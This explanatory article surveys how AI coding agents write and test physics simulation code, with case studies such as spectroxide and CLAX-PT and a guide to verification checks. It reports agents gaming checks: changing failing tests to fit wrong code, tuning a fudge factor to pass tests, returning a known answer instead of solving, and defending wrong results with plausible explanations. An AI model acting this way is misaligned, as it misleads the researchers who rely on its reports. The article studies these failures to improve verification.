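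For comparisons closer to the black hole, Shukla and colleagues trained a neural network to find the map between two coordinate systems. The network converts each point's old coordinates to new ones, the metric is transformed to match, and training reduces the difference between the result and a known metric. For a black hole without spin, the map turned a metric that changed with time into the stationary Schwarzschild solution, so the changes came from the coordinates. For a disturbed spinning black hole, no exact match exists, and the fit can hide part of the real disturbance by adjusting the mass and spin. They therefore compared the fitted values with those measured at the horizon.

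Neither kind of comparison catches a mistake that both runs share. If an agent starts them with the same incorrect masses, they will agree.

### Restoring deleted parts of the Einstein Toolkit

The Einstein Toolkit is a large open collection of programs for simulating black holes, neutron stars and other relativistic systems. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a test for agents by deleting one source file at a time from its modules. The agent gets the documentation and the rest of the code, and has to write the missing file. The agent's version passes if the results of the test simulations match stored reference results.

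On the benchmark's relativity tasks, which also include some from the grid library AMReX, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate at 45.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 44.1% and ByteDance's Seed1.8 solved 34.5%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes one of these tasks in detail. The missing file sets up between one and four black holes at rest, using

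ψ = 1 + Σ mᵢ/(2rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the distance from the i-th puncture. The toolkit can store the result in two ways. In the "physical" form, the metric contains the factor ψ⁴. In the "static conformal" form, the stored metric is exactly that of flat space, and ψ is a separate variable. Anyone who looked only at the metric in the second form would find no black hole, and at the horizon of a single one the two forms differ by a factor of 16.

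Seed1.8 found the formula in the documentation and worked out the derivatives of ψ. To avoid dividing by zero at a puncture, it copied a technique from a neighbouring file and replaced r with (r⁴ + ε⁴)^(1/4), where ε is a small length. At r = 10ε, this changes r by only 0.0025%. ByteDance Seed counts the task as solved, but the agent couldn't run the full toolkit because nobody had configured a build environment. It relied instead on partial compilation and on reading the expected outputs.

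The task mostly involves translating a documented formula into code, in coordinates that have already been chosen. The tests compare components of the metric, so they would reject a correct black hole described in other coordinates. That is reasonable for code that replaces an existing part of a program, but the task doesn't test whether an agent can tell a coordinate effect from a physical one.

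Another of the tasks, on a wormhole, shows that checking the constraints can miss a large error. Here ψ is an infinite sum of terms like those above, one for each integer n. The agent's program left out the term for n = 0, which should equal 1, and gave the terms with negative n the wrong sign. The largest value of one metric component came out as 2.26 instead of 80.18, so the program failed its test. Duston and colleagues could repair it by changing two lines.

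Monitoring the constraints would not have revealed either mistake. For this kind of starting data, the Hamiltonian constraint reduces to ∇²ψ = 0. Each term in the sum satisfies that equation away from its own source, as does any constant, so the equation still holds with the wrong signs and a missing 1. Two simple physical checks would have caught the errors. Far from the wormhole, ψ should approach 1, but the agent's version approaches 0. Its terms also cancel on the plane halfway between the two mouths, which makes ψ zero there and shrinks all distances on the plane to zero.

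### Few documented coordinate artifacts

There seem to be few documented cases of an agent presenting a coordinate effect as a physical one. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because benchmarks that compare an agent's numbers with a reference in the same coordinates don't test for them.

The closest case comes from Islam's project, in which AI agents wrote most of the code for simulating a small black hole orbiting a larger one. The part of the code that corrects the orbit for the smaller body's mass agreed with known results for equatorial orbits but was wrong by factors of 1.8 to 4.7 for inclined orbits.

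A comparison with published data revealed the discrepancy, and a symmetry argument confirmed that the code was wrong. If the large black hole doesn't spin, it has no equator, and an orbit's inclination depends only on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes turns an inclined circular orbit into an equatorial one, so a scalar quantity, such as the rate of a clock on the orbit, can't depend on the inclination. In the agents' program, it did depend on the inclination, and the search for the cause found three separate defects.

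The cause was faulty code rather than a misread coordinate, but the rotation test would catch either. The test works only for black holes that don't spin, because a spinning black hole has a real axis and an orbit's inclination to it has physical effects. It would therefore miss an error that appears only with spin, so comparison with published results for inclined orbits around spinning black holes is also necessary.

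### Chan's search for better coordinates

A good choice of coordinates can also make a simulation much faster. Chi-kwan Chan, an astrophysicist at the University of Arizona, uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for such coordinates. Chan studies the thin, hot plasma around black holes, where electrons and ions rarely collide and instead spiral around magnetic field lines. OpenAI's *How an astrophysicist uses Codex to help simulate black holes* (2026) explains that standard programs must take extremely short time steps to follow every turn of the spiral.

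A textbook case shows how new coordinates can help. In a uniform magnetic field, a particle circles around a centre:

x = X + ρ cos(Ωt), y = Y − ρ sin(Ωt)

A program that tracks a particle's x and y needs many steps per turn. It can take far longer steps if it tracks the centre (X, Y), the radius ρ and the angle Ωt instead, because X, Y and ρ stay constant and Ωt grows at a steady rate. Near a black hole, the centre drifts and the radius changes, but usually much more slowly than the particle turns.

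Chan had suspected that this kind of change of description would work, but there were too many possibilities to explore by hand. In OpenAI's *Creating new simulations of black holes with Codex*, Chan says that devising ten new approximations would take ten days without Codex but takes minutes with it. Chan also says that the new coordinate transformations and algorithms can make the calculations 1,000 times faster.

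OpenAI doesn't say which calculation ran a thousand times faster, or how accurate it was. In its other article, OpenAI says more cautiously that the algorithms could eventually make simulations with trillions of particles possible if the approaches succeed. The University of Arizona (2026) likewise describes them as candidates that could greatly speed up the work.

Codex derives candidate algorithms and helps to test them against known solutions. Some turn out to be wrong, which Chan considers acceptable because the tests can reveal the errors. Chan still implements and verifies each approximation. The tests need to include fields that vary from place to place, because the centre of the spiral doesn't drift in a uniform field, so a method that ignored drift would pass. Some of the fields should change noticeably within a single turn, where the separation into a slow centre and a fast spiral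 begins to fail.

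## Wrong physics code that passes its tests

A program can be free of numerical and coordinate artifacts and still contain the wrong equation. Developers usually guard against this with automated tests, but an agent often writes the tests as well as the program. Two detailed accounts from 2026 describe how Claude Code wrote cosmology software that passed all its tests even though its physics was wrong.

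### Building spectroxide

The cosmic microwave background has very nearly the spectrum of a blackbody, an ideal object whose glow depends only on its temperature. Anything that released energy in the early universe, such as decaying dark matter, would have distorted this spectrum slightly. The COBE satellite found no distortion larger than about 50 parts per million. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) presents a program that predicts such distortions and describes how Claude wrote it.

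The shape of a distortion depends on when the energy was released. Cosmologists label times by redshift z, where 1 + z is the factor by which the universe has expanded since then. Energy released before z ≈ 2,000,000 produces a slightly hotter blackbody, which is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Energy released between z ≈ 2,000,000 and z ≈ 300,000 leaves a "μ distortion", and energy released after z ≈ 10,000 leaves a "y distortion".

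The program has to simulate three processes. In Compton scattering, photons and electrons exchange energy but the number of photons stays the same. Double Compton scattering and bremsstrahlung create and absorb photons. The equations are well known, but no open-source program solved them in full, so Claude had no reference code to copy or test against, unlike in the Boltzmann solver project, where it had CLASS. It had only published papers and some tables of results from CosmoTherm, an established program.

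Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, built the first version in about 21 hours of active time over two days and four sessions. The physicists asked for a solver in the programming language Rust and supplied the key papers. Claude wrote 3,100 lines and 54 tests in the first session, then audited its own work. It found several errors, including a 40% error in the cooling of matter and a 5% violation of energy conservation, and fixed them in the third session. By the end, Claude had produced 5,600 lines of Rust, 101 tests, a Python interface and the beginnings of a paper.

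The physicists then worked intensively with Claude for about three weeks. They chose what to add, compared Claude's plots with published ones and rarely read the code. The version Baker and colleagues released in April had about 400 tests, and the one published in December has more than 950.

### Five bugs

The largest error was in bremsstrahlung. The program measures time in units of the average time between a photon's collisions with electrons, and in these units the emission coefficient must be a pure number. Claude's formula mistakenly divided the coefficient by the number of electrons per cubic metre. At z = 10,000 that number is about 2 × 10¹¹, so the program had almost no bremsstrahlung. A correct result can't depend on the choice of units, but this error would have been a million times smaller with densities in electrons per cubic centimetre.

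The code passed 375 tests despite this bug. Most of them couldn't have caught it because they added energy as heat, and in that case double Compton scattering dominates and bremsstrahlung hardly matters. The tests that did depend on bremsstrahlung took their expected values from the program's own output. The physicists found the bug when they simulated the injection of photons at a single frequency and compared the result with a published calculation.

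Another bug broke the balance between emission and absorption. The net rate at which photons appear at a given frequency should be proportional to

(K/x³) [1 − n(eˣ − 1)]

but Claude wrote

(K/x³) (1 − n)

Here K is the emission coefficient, x the photon's energy divided by the typical thermal energy, and n the number of photons per quantum state. In a blackbody, n = 1/(eˣ − 1), so the correct bracket is zero and n stays constant. Claude's bracket is 0.42 at x = 1, so photons would keep appearing in radiation already in equilibrium. For energy released at z = 1,000,000, the program gave a μ distortion of 0.66 times the fractional energy release, instead of about 1.16 times. The physicists noticed because they knew roughly what the ratio should be. Evidently none of the tests compared it closely with a known value.

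Two more bugs concerned where energy goes. Numerical error makes the radiation gain or lose a little energy at each time step, and the program compensates by adding a correction to the spectrum. The correction should have the shape of a uniform temperature change, which the program later removes because nobody can observe it. Claude instead chose a shape based on Compton scattering, and over hundreds of steps the corrections built up into a false y distortion.

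Claude also mishandled the injection of low-energy photons. The plasma absorbs these photons and heats up, and Compton scattering then passes the energy back to the radiation, which distorts its spectrum. Claude skipped the heating and returned the energy directly to the radiation as a temperature change, so the predicted distortion had the wrong shape. The total energy was correct in both cases, so tests of energy conservation passed.

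The last bug removed an effect altogether. As the universe expands, electrons cool faster than radiation does, so they are always slightly colder than the radiation and draw a little energy from it. Let ρ be the electron temperature divided by the radiation temperature, and let Λ measure how strongly the expansion cools the electrons. Without any injected energy, the ratio should be

ρ = 1/(1 + Λ)

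Claude had written the cooling term as −Λ(ρ − 1) instead of −Λρ, which gives

ρ = (1 + Λ)/(1 + Λ) = 1

The electrons therefore never became colder than the radiation, so the code missed a μ distortion of about −3 × 10⁻⁹. The tests injected enough energy to produce distortions thousands of times larger. A run with no injected energy would have given zero, which is wrong but looks plausible. The physicists found the error while reviewing the manuscript, when they saw that the equation in its appendix made no sense.

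### Tests that take their answers from the program

Self-calibrated tests, like the bremsstrahlung tests, take their expected values from the output of the program under test. They detect when a later edit changes a result, but if the result was wrong to begin with, they pass with the error in place and fail when someone corrects it. Baker and colleagues found that Claude wrote tests like this unless told otherwise, and that it tended to change failing tests to fit the code.

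Comparing the program's output with one independent value would have exposed the missing bremsstrahlung. At z ≈ 10,000, the optical depth is about 24 for photons with a thousandth of the typical thermal energy, so only about four in a hundred billion (e⁻²⁴) escape absorption. In Claude's program, nearly all of them would have escaped. The project now requires contributors to name an independent source for every expected value, such as an exact formula, a published result or a conservation law.

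The physicists also began requiring Claude to check the units of every rate coefficient. Claude did this reliably when asked, and Baker and colleagues say that bugs became noticeably rarer and less severe afterwards. They didn't count the bugs, though, and the program was also maturing. Claude's own audit had already found a bremsstrahlung coefficient with the wrong units during the first two days, so a single unit check is not enough.

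*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends deliberately breaking the code, such as by changing a "less than" sign to a "greater than" sign, to see whether any test fails. This exposes tests that miss such errors. It would not have exposed the bremsstrahlung bug, because a test calibrated to the wrong rate also fails when someone changes that rate.

Newer models still write self-calibrated tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines 249 incorrect programs for solid mechanics problems that agents had tested and submitted. Language models classified how the agents' checks had failed. In 28.5% of cases, the tests shared an error with the program, and in 12% the agent changed a test or its interpretation of the result to accommodate a discrepancy. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation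 that matched its wrong output. The most common problem, found in 73% of cases, was tests that left out relevant situations, such as distorted meshes. These percentages cover only incorrect programs, so they don't show how often agents' tests are sound.

Agents can write good tests when the correct behaviour is easier to specify. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) planted faults in software and found that tests by Claude models from version 4.6 onwards were no weaker than the human-written tests of two large general-purpose projects, Django and Pandas. Opus 4.6 also began *spectroxide*. The difference may be that a programmer usually knows what a web page or a table of data should look like, whereas the right bremsstrahlung rate has to come from physics.

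### Plausible explanations for wrong results

When the physicists questioned a wrong result, Claude usually defended it. It explained the missing bremsstrahlung by claiming that double Compton scattering dominates at all redshifts, although bremsstrahlung takes over below z ≈ 100,000. It attributed the low μ distortion to unusually efficient thermalisation, the process that turns distortions back into a blackbody. Baker and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure they saw, because the explanations hindered debugging.

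Both explanations fit the program's output, so repeating the run or asking Claude to explain further could not show which was right. The physicists settled this by insisting on a check with a definite answer, such as the units of a coefficient or the condition that a blackbody stays a blackbody. When they pointed out that the ratio of double Compton scattering to bremsstrahlung at z = 1,000,000 should be about 17, not 10¹¹, Claude traced the bug efficiently, but it made much less progress when they said only that a spectrum looked wrong.

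Claude's diagnoses are often right, which makes the wrong ones harder to spot. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by Claude and found that Claude was accurate in 89% of responses that diagnosed the cause of a problem and 79% of those that proposed a design change. A correct explanation also doesn't prove that the code is correct. In 20 of the OpenFOAM runs in *OSWorld-Science*, a setting contradicted the task, yet the agent's reply described the physics correctly in most of them.

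### What the review agents caught and missed

Baker and colleagues also had other agents review the code, including OpenAI's Codex and specialised Claude agents. These agents started without the development history, so they had no earlier explanations to defend. They were most effective when told that someone else had written the code and that the physicists wanted to publish a critical rebuttal. Language models tend to agree with the user, so this framing led them to look for faults. The reviewers found real bugs, including a mismatch between two energy integrals, but they also raised false alarms that a physicist had to separate from the real bugs.

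Review agents missed a bug in the electron cooling term. After Claude had fixed an earlier bug in that term, the physicists asked the agents to audit that part of the program again, and they reported no remaining problems. A comparison with CosmoTherm's tables then showed a discrepancy, which the development agent dismissed as expected behaviour. Claude found the second bug, a missing normalisation, only after a physicist checked the electron temperature separately.

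A referee of the paper ran a separate AI review and found two defects that everyone had missed. An example in the instructions didn't work, and the Python version of a formula for the survival of injected photons treated the ionisation of the gas too simply. Claude had corrected the Rust version earlier but not the Python one. The team then added a test that compares the two versions at several hundred points, and its first run revealed five more differences. None of this affected the main solver, although some limits on injected photons changed.

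*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested this kind of review on 65 planted defects and 69 changes without a planted defect. Of the eight models compared, the three GPT models caught the most defects and also wrongly rejected the most clean changes. In all 113 of these false rejections, they judged the tests inadequate, and most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses, so some false alarms may be worth reading.

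### CLAX-PT and direction-dependent damping

In April 2026, the cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen supervised Claude Code's work on CLAX-PT, a module that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 working days and 57 sessions with Claude's Sonnet and Opus models (Nguyen 2026, *Physics Is All You Need?*). Unlike *spectroxide*, the project had a reference code, CLASS-PT. Claude compared the module's output with CLASS-PT's in a series of oracle tests, which existed before the module did. The finished module has about 2,100 lines and calculates nine spectra, nearly all of them to within 1% of the reference.

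Nguyen lists 15 issues and credits the agent with resolving ten of them alone. Most were mistakes in transcribing formulas and conventions, such as a matrix stored in the wrong order. Nguyen's hints sped up two more, and the other three needed a physicist's judgement. The count of ten is somewhat generous because, according to the paper's appendix, it includes the agent's introduction of the fudge factor described below, which was a new error.

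The hardest problem concerned sound waves in the early universe. They left a slight preference for galaxies to lie a certain distance apart, which appears as small wiggles in the power spectrum, a measure of how strongly galaxies cluster on each scale. Since then, matter has moved around and blurred the pattern. A standard calculation therefore multiplies the wiggles by

e^(−k²Σ²)

where k is larger for smaller scales and Σ measures how far matter has moved.

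The blurring looks stronger along our line of sight. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion also changes the redshift, so displacements towards or away from us look exaggerated. *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (2018) derives the resulting formula. Apart from a small correction, it is

Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] Σ²

where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows. Here μ has nothing to do with the μ distortion. It is 0 for a pattern that varies across the line of sight and 1 for one that varies along it. At the redshift of Nguyen's tests, 0.38, f is about 0.7, so Σ² is about 2.9 times larger along the line of sight. On a scale where 61% of a wiggle survives in the direction across it, only 24% survives along it.

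Claude's design averaged over directions in advance and stored the results as fixed numbers. The simplest term shows why this failed. Galaxy motions strengthen the clustering by a factor of (1 + fμ²)², which for f = 0.7 averages 1.56 over all directions. The program can multiply the damping by 1.56 at every scale only if the damping is the same in every direction. Otherwise the damping has to be included in the average, and the right number changes with scale. It is 1.44 on a scale where the damping across the line of sight removes 10% of the wiggle, and 1.08 where it removes 39%.

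Adding more terms of the same type doesn't make the result exact, because the exponential contains every even power of μ. *Anisotropic three-point statistics of the peculiar velocity and galaxy density fields* (2026) has the same problem in a related calculation and tests how many terms are enough.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

The three spectra that don't include galaxy motions soon agreed with the reference to within 1%. The other six, which describe how clustering varies with direction, were wrong by 8% to 86%. Over 33 sessions, Claude adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared its matrices with the reference code's, but each change improved one spectrum and made another worse.

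Nguyen had required a shared log to keep later sessions from repeating failed attempts, and they didn't repeat them. But every session tried something new within the same design, so the log looked like methodical progress. The oracle tests showed large errors throughout, but they couldn't show that the cause was the design rather than a coefficient. Nguyen writes that the tests missed all three issues that required a physicist, which isn't quite true of this one because of those errors.

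Early on, while exploring CLASS-PT, Claude had found two versions of the calculation, one with the same damping in all directions and one with direction-dependent damping, and had chosen the first, which was simpler. Nguyen later asked it to consider whether its design could represent the physics. Claude defended the design and went back to working on the coefficients. It changed course only when Nguyen named direction-dependent damping as the missing physics. It then rewrote the program in a single session to calculate the full spectrum at several angles and average the results numerically. The errors fell to 1–2%, and four of the six spectra were immediately within 1%.

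Nguyen now recommends that a person step in after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have stopped the search at around session 30 instead of 56. The person also has to bring something specific, since the general request to reconsider had achieved nothing.

### The fudge factor 0.27

After the redesign, two spectra still had errors of 1–2%. Claude traced these to the part of the formula that damps the wiggles,

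e^(−k²Σ²) (1 + k²Σ²)

Another part of the calculation already includes some of the damping, and the bracket prevents it from being counted twice. Claude changed the bracket to 1 + αk²Σ², tried values of α between 0 and 1, and found that α = 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of the reference. This version passed every test, and Claude saved it.

The number 0.27 has no basis in the theory. The correct coefficient is 1, and the real mistake was that this part of the program still used the same damping in every direction. *Euclid preparation* (2026) gives the correct formula, with the direction-dependent Σ² in both the exponential and the bracket. On a scale where k²Σ² is 0.5, Claude's change reduces the surviving wiggle from 91% to 69%. The wiggles are a few percent of the spectrum, so the total changes by about 1%, roughly the size of the error the change was meant to remove.

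Nguyen had forbidden fudge factors from the start, but Claude didn't recognise α as one because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. When Nguyen asked where α came from, Claude confirmed that it corresponded to nothing in the theory and wasn't in CLASS-PT. Setting α to 0 pushed errors above 1% even in spectra computed without galaxy motions, which showed that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Fifty minutes after introducing α, Claude removed it and moved the calculation inside the average over angles, a three-line change. All nine spectra then passed without a tuned number.

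Claude had chosen 0.27 to fit one set of cosmological parameters at one redshift. The mismatch this value covered up depends on f, which changes with the parameters and the redshift. In the example used in the 2018 derivation, f is 0.48 at redshift 0, so the damping exponent is 2.2 times larger along the line of sight instead of 2.9. The same α can't compensate in both cases. Mishra-Sharma had seen this weakness in the parent project, where Claude tested at only one point for a while.

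Nguyen recommends comparing the program with the reference for several sets of parameters, which should expose a number tuned at a single point. The plan had included such comparisons from the beginning, but this number was caught by asking where it came from and setting it to zero. Nguyen suggests an automatic check that sets every tuned coefficient to zero before the agent can save its code.

A fudge factor is easier to find when the program is meant to match a reference code, because a correct program should need no tuning. When a model is fitted to measurements, some tuning is legitimate and can hide an error. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* tested agents on planted mistakes. The agents caught sign, unit and arithmetic errors well but had trouble with a missing correction for diffusion through porous material. Fitting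 can hide an error like this by shifting other parameters. The team used a separately built COMSOL model to find silent errors in its own instructions.

### Supervision and stronger models

Nguyen concludes that the finished code could be trusted mainly because of the supervision, not the model's capability. The account shows convincingly that this agent needed supervision, but it can't show that supervision mattered more than capability, because nobody gave the same task to a stronger model or to the same model under different supervision. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record has no cases in which a physicist's advice made things worse.

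Baker and colleagues likewise made no controlled comparison between models. The two projects also aren't fully independent. Both used Claude Code on cosmology in early 2026, and Mishra-Sharma co-wrote *spectroxide* and worked with Nguyen on the parent project of CLAX-PT. Both projects' session transcripts were deleted before anyone thought to keep them, so parts of the accounts rely on notes, saved code and memory. Baker and colleagues advise others to archive the transcripts.

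Hamdi and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the choice of model. They gave 15 models the same 17 programming tasks, five times each, without letting them run any code. Success rates ranged from 33% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87% for Claude Fable 5.1. But newer models were not always much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, succeeded in 80% of attempts and the later Gemini 4 Argon in 82%, a difference of two programs out of 85.

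Fable 5.1 was the best programmer but a worse tester than GPT-6 Astra. Only half of Fable's tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 83% of Astra's. After analysing how agents failed to catch their own errors, Hamdi and colleagues also gave the two jobs to separate agents. Astra wrote programs and Fable tested them, and then they swapped roles. The tester saw the task description and a compiled version of the program but not its source code, and the tester had to approve the program before it could be submitted.

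With Astra as programmer, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 when Astra worked alone in a single attempt. With Fable as programmer, 75 were correct, compared with 74 when Fable worked alone. In one task, Fable's first program matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places, but Astra tried other loads and meshes and found that shifting an object's whole boundary by the same amount moved an interior point by the wrong distance. Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative and fixed it.

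How the work is arranged therefore seems to matter as well as the model, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the pairs could run and revise their code and Astra and Fable, working alone, could not. Hamdi and colleagues call for a test against single agents with the same computing budget.

Agents also remain poor judges of their own work in ordinary software. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents including Claude Opus 5.5 added features to a program in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed hidden tests only 53% of the time. After a failed stage, agents overlooked the earlier error 95% of the time.

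In *FUSION* (2026), a general-purpose assistant used the wrong radius convention in the input file for a nuclear reaction calculation, which made every radius 22% too large. The program still produced a smooth curve and gave no warning. The paper's own agent modifies an input file that is known to work instead of writing one from scratch, and it must pass a numerical check before it reports a result.

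*Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) is the fullest of the newer accounts. Ho used coding agents in July and August to build a program for astrophysical gases and magnetic fields. Of the 60 sessions, Ho accepted the code from 20 without correction, corrected or redirected the work during code review in 27, steered the design in 12, and later threw out the result of one. In 12 sessions, the agents needed help mainly with the physics or the numerical method.

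One error resembled those in *spectroxide*. An agent added a method that reduces numerical dissipation in slow flows but left out a pressure term, and the omission cancelled the improvement. The program still passed the standard shock tests because these involve fast flows. A slow-flow test would have been more relevant. Ho found the error by checking the algebra line by line against the original paper.

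Ho lets agents write the test programs but decides what they should test and approves every tolerance, because an agent can make a test pass by allowing a larger error. Ho bases some of the limits on the program's own results. For example, Ho measures how fast the error shrinks on finer grids, confirms that this rate agrees with the theory of the method, and only then sets the minimum passing rate just below it.

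## Tests that expose errors in a simulation

A test needs an independent expected value, which can come from a reference code. It can also come from units, symmetries, conservation laws and the way errors shrink on finer grids, even when nobody knows the answer. Some of these checks take a minute by hand and others take dozens of runs, so an agent should start with the quickest.

### Dimensional analysis

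All terms in an equation must have the same units. In the rod program, the temperature differences are multiplied by s = αΔt/Δx². Its units are m²/s times s divided by m², which cancel to leave a pure number, as they should. Suppose an agent forgets the square and writes αΔt/Δx. With a spacing of 0.02 m, the result is 50 times too small, so heat spreads 50 times too slowly. The program stays stable and draws a smooth curve, but the faulty formula has units of metres, so a units check can find the mistake before anyone runs the program. An agent can also convert every input from metres to centimetres and run the program again. The temperatures should stay the same, but the faulty formula changes them.

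Recalculating dimensionless numbers from a run's inputs takes just as little work. This check reveals a discrepancy in the results of Somasekharan and colleagues, whose agent, AI CFD Scientist, simulated seven jets at Reynolds numbers labelled 60 to 600. All seven had a slot width of 0.01 m and a viscosity of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s. With these values, the peak speeds of the first three jets match their labels of 60, 90 and 120 exactly. But the jets labelled 150, 200 and 600 reached 0.24, 0.33 and 0.60 m/s, which correspond to Reynolds numbers of 160, 220 and 400. Either the labels or the speeds are wrong. The paper treats the rise from 0.09 to 0.60 m/s as the expected scaling, but this is a factor of only 6.7, and a tenfold increase in Reynolds number requires a tenfold increase in speed.

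Dimensional analysis can't detect a wrong sign or a wrong pure number, such as a missing ½. It would have exposed the bremsstrahlung bug in *spectroxide* but not the 0.27 in CLAX-PT.

### Limiting cases and symmetries

A limiting-case test sets a parameter to a value, often zero, for which the answer is known. In another of its tasks, AI CFD Scientist changed a turbulence model by multiplying one term by a factor that depends on how the fluid stretches and rotates. A coefficient β sets the strength of the change. At β = 0 the factor is 1, which restores the original model, and the new code gave the same maximum speed as that model, 1.5959 m/s, and the same error in wall friction. Two general-purpose research agents, ARIS and DeepScientist, did the same task without this check.

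The match at β = 0 is good evidence that the agent didn't damage the rest of the model, but it doesn't test the new formula, which is switched off at that value. The result would have been the same if the agent had swapped stretching and rotation in the formula. Testing the formula requires a flow for which a person can calculate the factor by hand, such as parallel layers sliding past each other, where the rates of stretching and rotation are equal.

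Scaling laws provide a similar test. The equations for a frictionless gas contain no fixed pressure scale, so raising the inlet pressure of a nozzle by 10% should raise the exit pressure and the mass flow by 10% and leave the exit Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) unchanged. When Oza and colleagues had their agent, CFD Forge, run this test, the exit pressure and mass flow both rose by a factor of 1.100 and the Mach number stayed at 1.513. A simulation with the wrong throat radius would also pass, because its flow scales in the same way.

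For a symmetry test, an agent mirrors, shifts or rotates the input and checks that the output changes to match. In a simulation of heat flow along a rod, for example, moving the hot end from left to right should flip the temperature curve. This test catches loops that skip a point at one end only, but not errors that preserve the symmetry, such as a diffusivity set to twice its correct value everywhere.

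### Conservation laws

To check conservation, the program adds up the mass in the simulated region at every step, along with the flow through the boundaries:

increase in stored mass = inflow − outflow

A mismatch points to a leak, a false source or a boundary that someone forgot to count.

Comparing only inflow and outflow can make a simulation that conserves mass appear to lose it. Oza and colleagues simulated gas flowing over a step at twice the speed of sound. At the end of the run, the outflow was 16% below the inflow because gas was piling up behind a shock moving upstream. With this stored gas included, the mismatch never exceeded 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the flow.

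Oza and colleagues point out that such a close balance is weak evidence of accuracy. A finite-volume program conserves mass to within rounding error even when the grid is far too coarse or the viscosity is wrong. An energy budget is more revealing because numerical dissipation shows up in it.

### Convergence tests

A convergence test repeats the calculation on at least three grids. Suppose the spacing halves each time, so the grid ratio r is 2, and the results are 0.9700, 0.9925 and 0.998125. The changes between them are

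0.9925 − 0.9700 = 0.0225

0.998125 − 0.9925 = 0.005625

If the error is proportional to the spacing to the power p, each change should be rᵖ times smaller than the one before. Here it is four times smaller, so

p = ln(0.0225/0.005625) / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2

This is the observed order of accuracy. If theory also predicts 2, the program is behaving as designed. An observed order of 1 would suggest a programming mistake, often at a boundary, or a jump in the solution. If the results go up and down instead of settling, the grids are still too coarse for the formula to apply.

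Once p is known, Richardson extrapolation estimates the result on an infinitely fine grid. The remaining error is the last change divided by rᵖ − 1, which is 3 in this case:

0.998125 + 0.005625/3 = 1.000

The grid convergence index turns the same estimate into a cautious error bar. It expresses the remaining error as a fraction of the finest result and multiplies it by a safety factor, usually 1.25 when there are three grids:

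1.25 × (0.005625/0.998125) / 3 ≈ 0.0023, or about 0.23%

The division by rᵖ − 1 matters most when the grids are nearly the same. AI CFD Scientist's mesh check, for example, uses a 5% refinement and a 5% limit on the change. For a second-order method, 1.05² − 1 is about 0.10, so a change just under the limit would correspond to an error of almost 50%.

The nozzle simulations by Oza and colleagues, who used four meshes but did not calculate a grid convergence index, have a milder version of this problem. The exit pressures were 53.14, 52.78, 52.57 and 52.43 kPa. The last change is 0.27%, well within their 0.5% limit, but the refinement ratio between the last two meshes is only 1.25, and the pressures converge at an order below 1. Even at order 1, the remaining error would be four times the last change, or about 1.1%.

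A more basic limitation of convergence tests is that they can't show whether a program solves the right equation, because none of these formulas contains the true answer. Suppose an agent left out a factor of 2 and the correct result in the first example is 2.000. The three results, the observed order and the 0.23% would be the same as before, but the program's answer would be about half the correct value. The faulty rod program also converged to the solution of the wrong equation.

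### Manufactured solutions

Measuring the true error requires an exact solution, which most equations don't have. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by choosing the solution first and then changing the equation to fit it. For the rod, we can choose u = e^(−t) cos πx and insert it in the heat equation:

∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x² = (απ² − 1) e^(−t) cos πx

The right-hand side would be zero if u solved the original equation. Adding it to the program as a heat source makes u the exact solution. The program then starts from cos πx, with the left end held at e^(−t). The right end stays insulated, which is consistent with u because u has zero slope at x = 1. The agent can compare the output with u on several grids and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

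The faulty rod program fails this test because its last point stays at the starting value of −1. After one unit of time the exact value there is −0.37, so the error is 0.63 on every grid.

A good choice of u makes every term in the equation contribute. If u were a straight line in x, its second derivative would be zero and the program would pass with any diffusivity. A smooth u does not test how the program handles shocks. The program must not have access to u, since some agents in the benchmark by Linghu and Wang returned the manufactured solution instead of solving the equation.

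A manufactured solution can't show that the intended equation is wrong for the real system. If heat escapes through the sides of the rod and the equation omits this loss, the source term derived from the equation omits it too, and the program still passes the test.

### Several parameter points

Comparing a simulation with a reference at several parameter points can expose tuned numbers like the one in CLAX-PT, but it takes more runs, and each run needs a reliable reference. With five parameters, raising and lowering one at a time takes 11 runs, including the central one, and testing every combination of high and low values takes 32.

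The most ambitious result from AI CFD Scientist has not yet been tested this way. Over 44 iterations, the agent modified a turbulence model to predict the friction along a channel floor with a repeating hill. The final model strengthens or weakens the turbulence in four patches, each with its own strength, position, width and height. These 16 adjustable numbers reduced the error against a detailed reference simulation by 7.89%. One patch is 8.69 hill heights along the channel, where the original model overestimated the friction most.

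All the tuning used one hill shape at one Reynolds number, so the model may well be a fit to this particular hill. Somasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on other flows and call it a candidate.

Comparison at many points still misses any error that the reference shares, and any that appears only outside the tested range.

### AutoMOOSE's Skeptic

Some systems now run checks like these automatically. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes six agents that set up, run and analyse simulations in MOOSE, an established framework for simulating materials. The last agent, the Skeptic, tries to prove each completed run wrong by testing it against physical laws.

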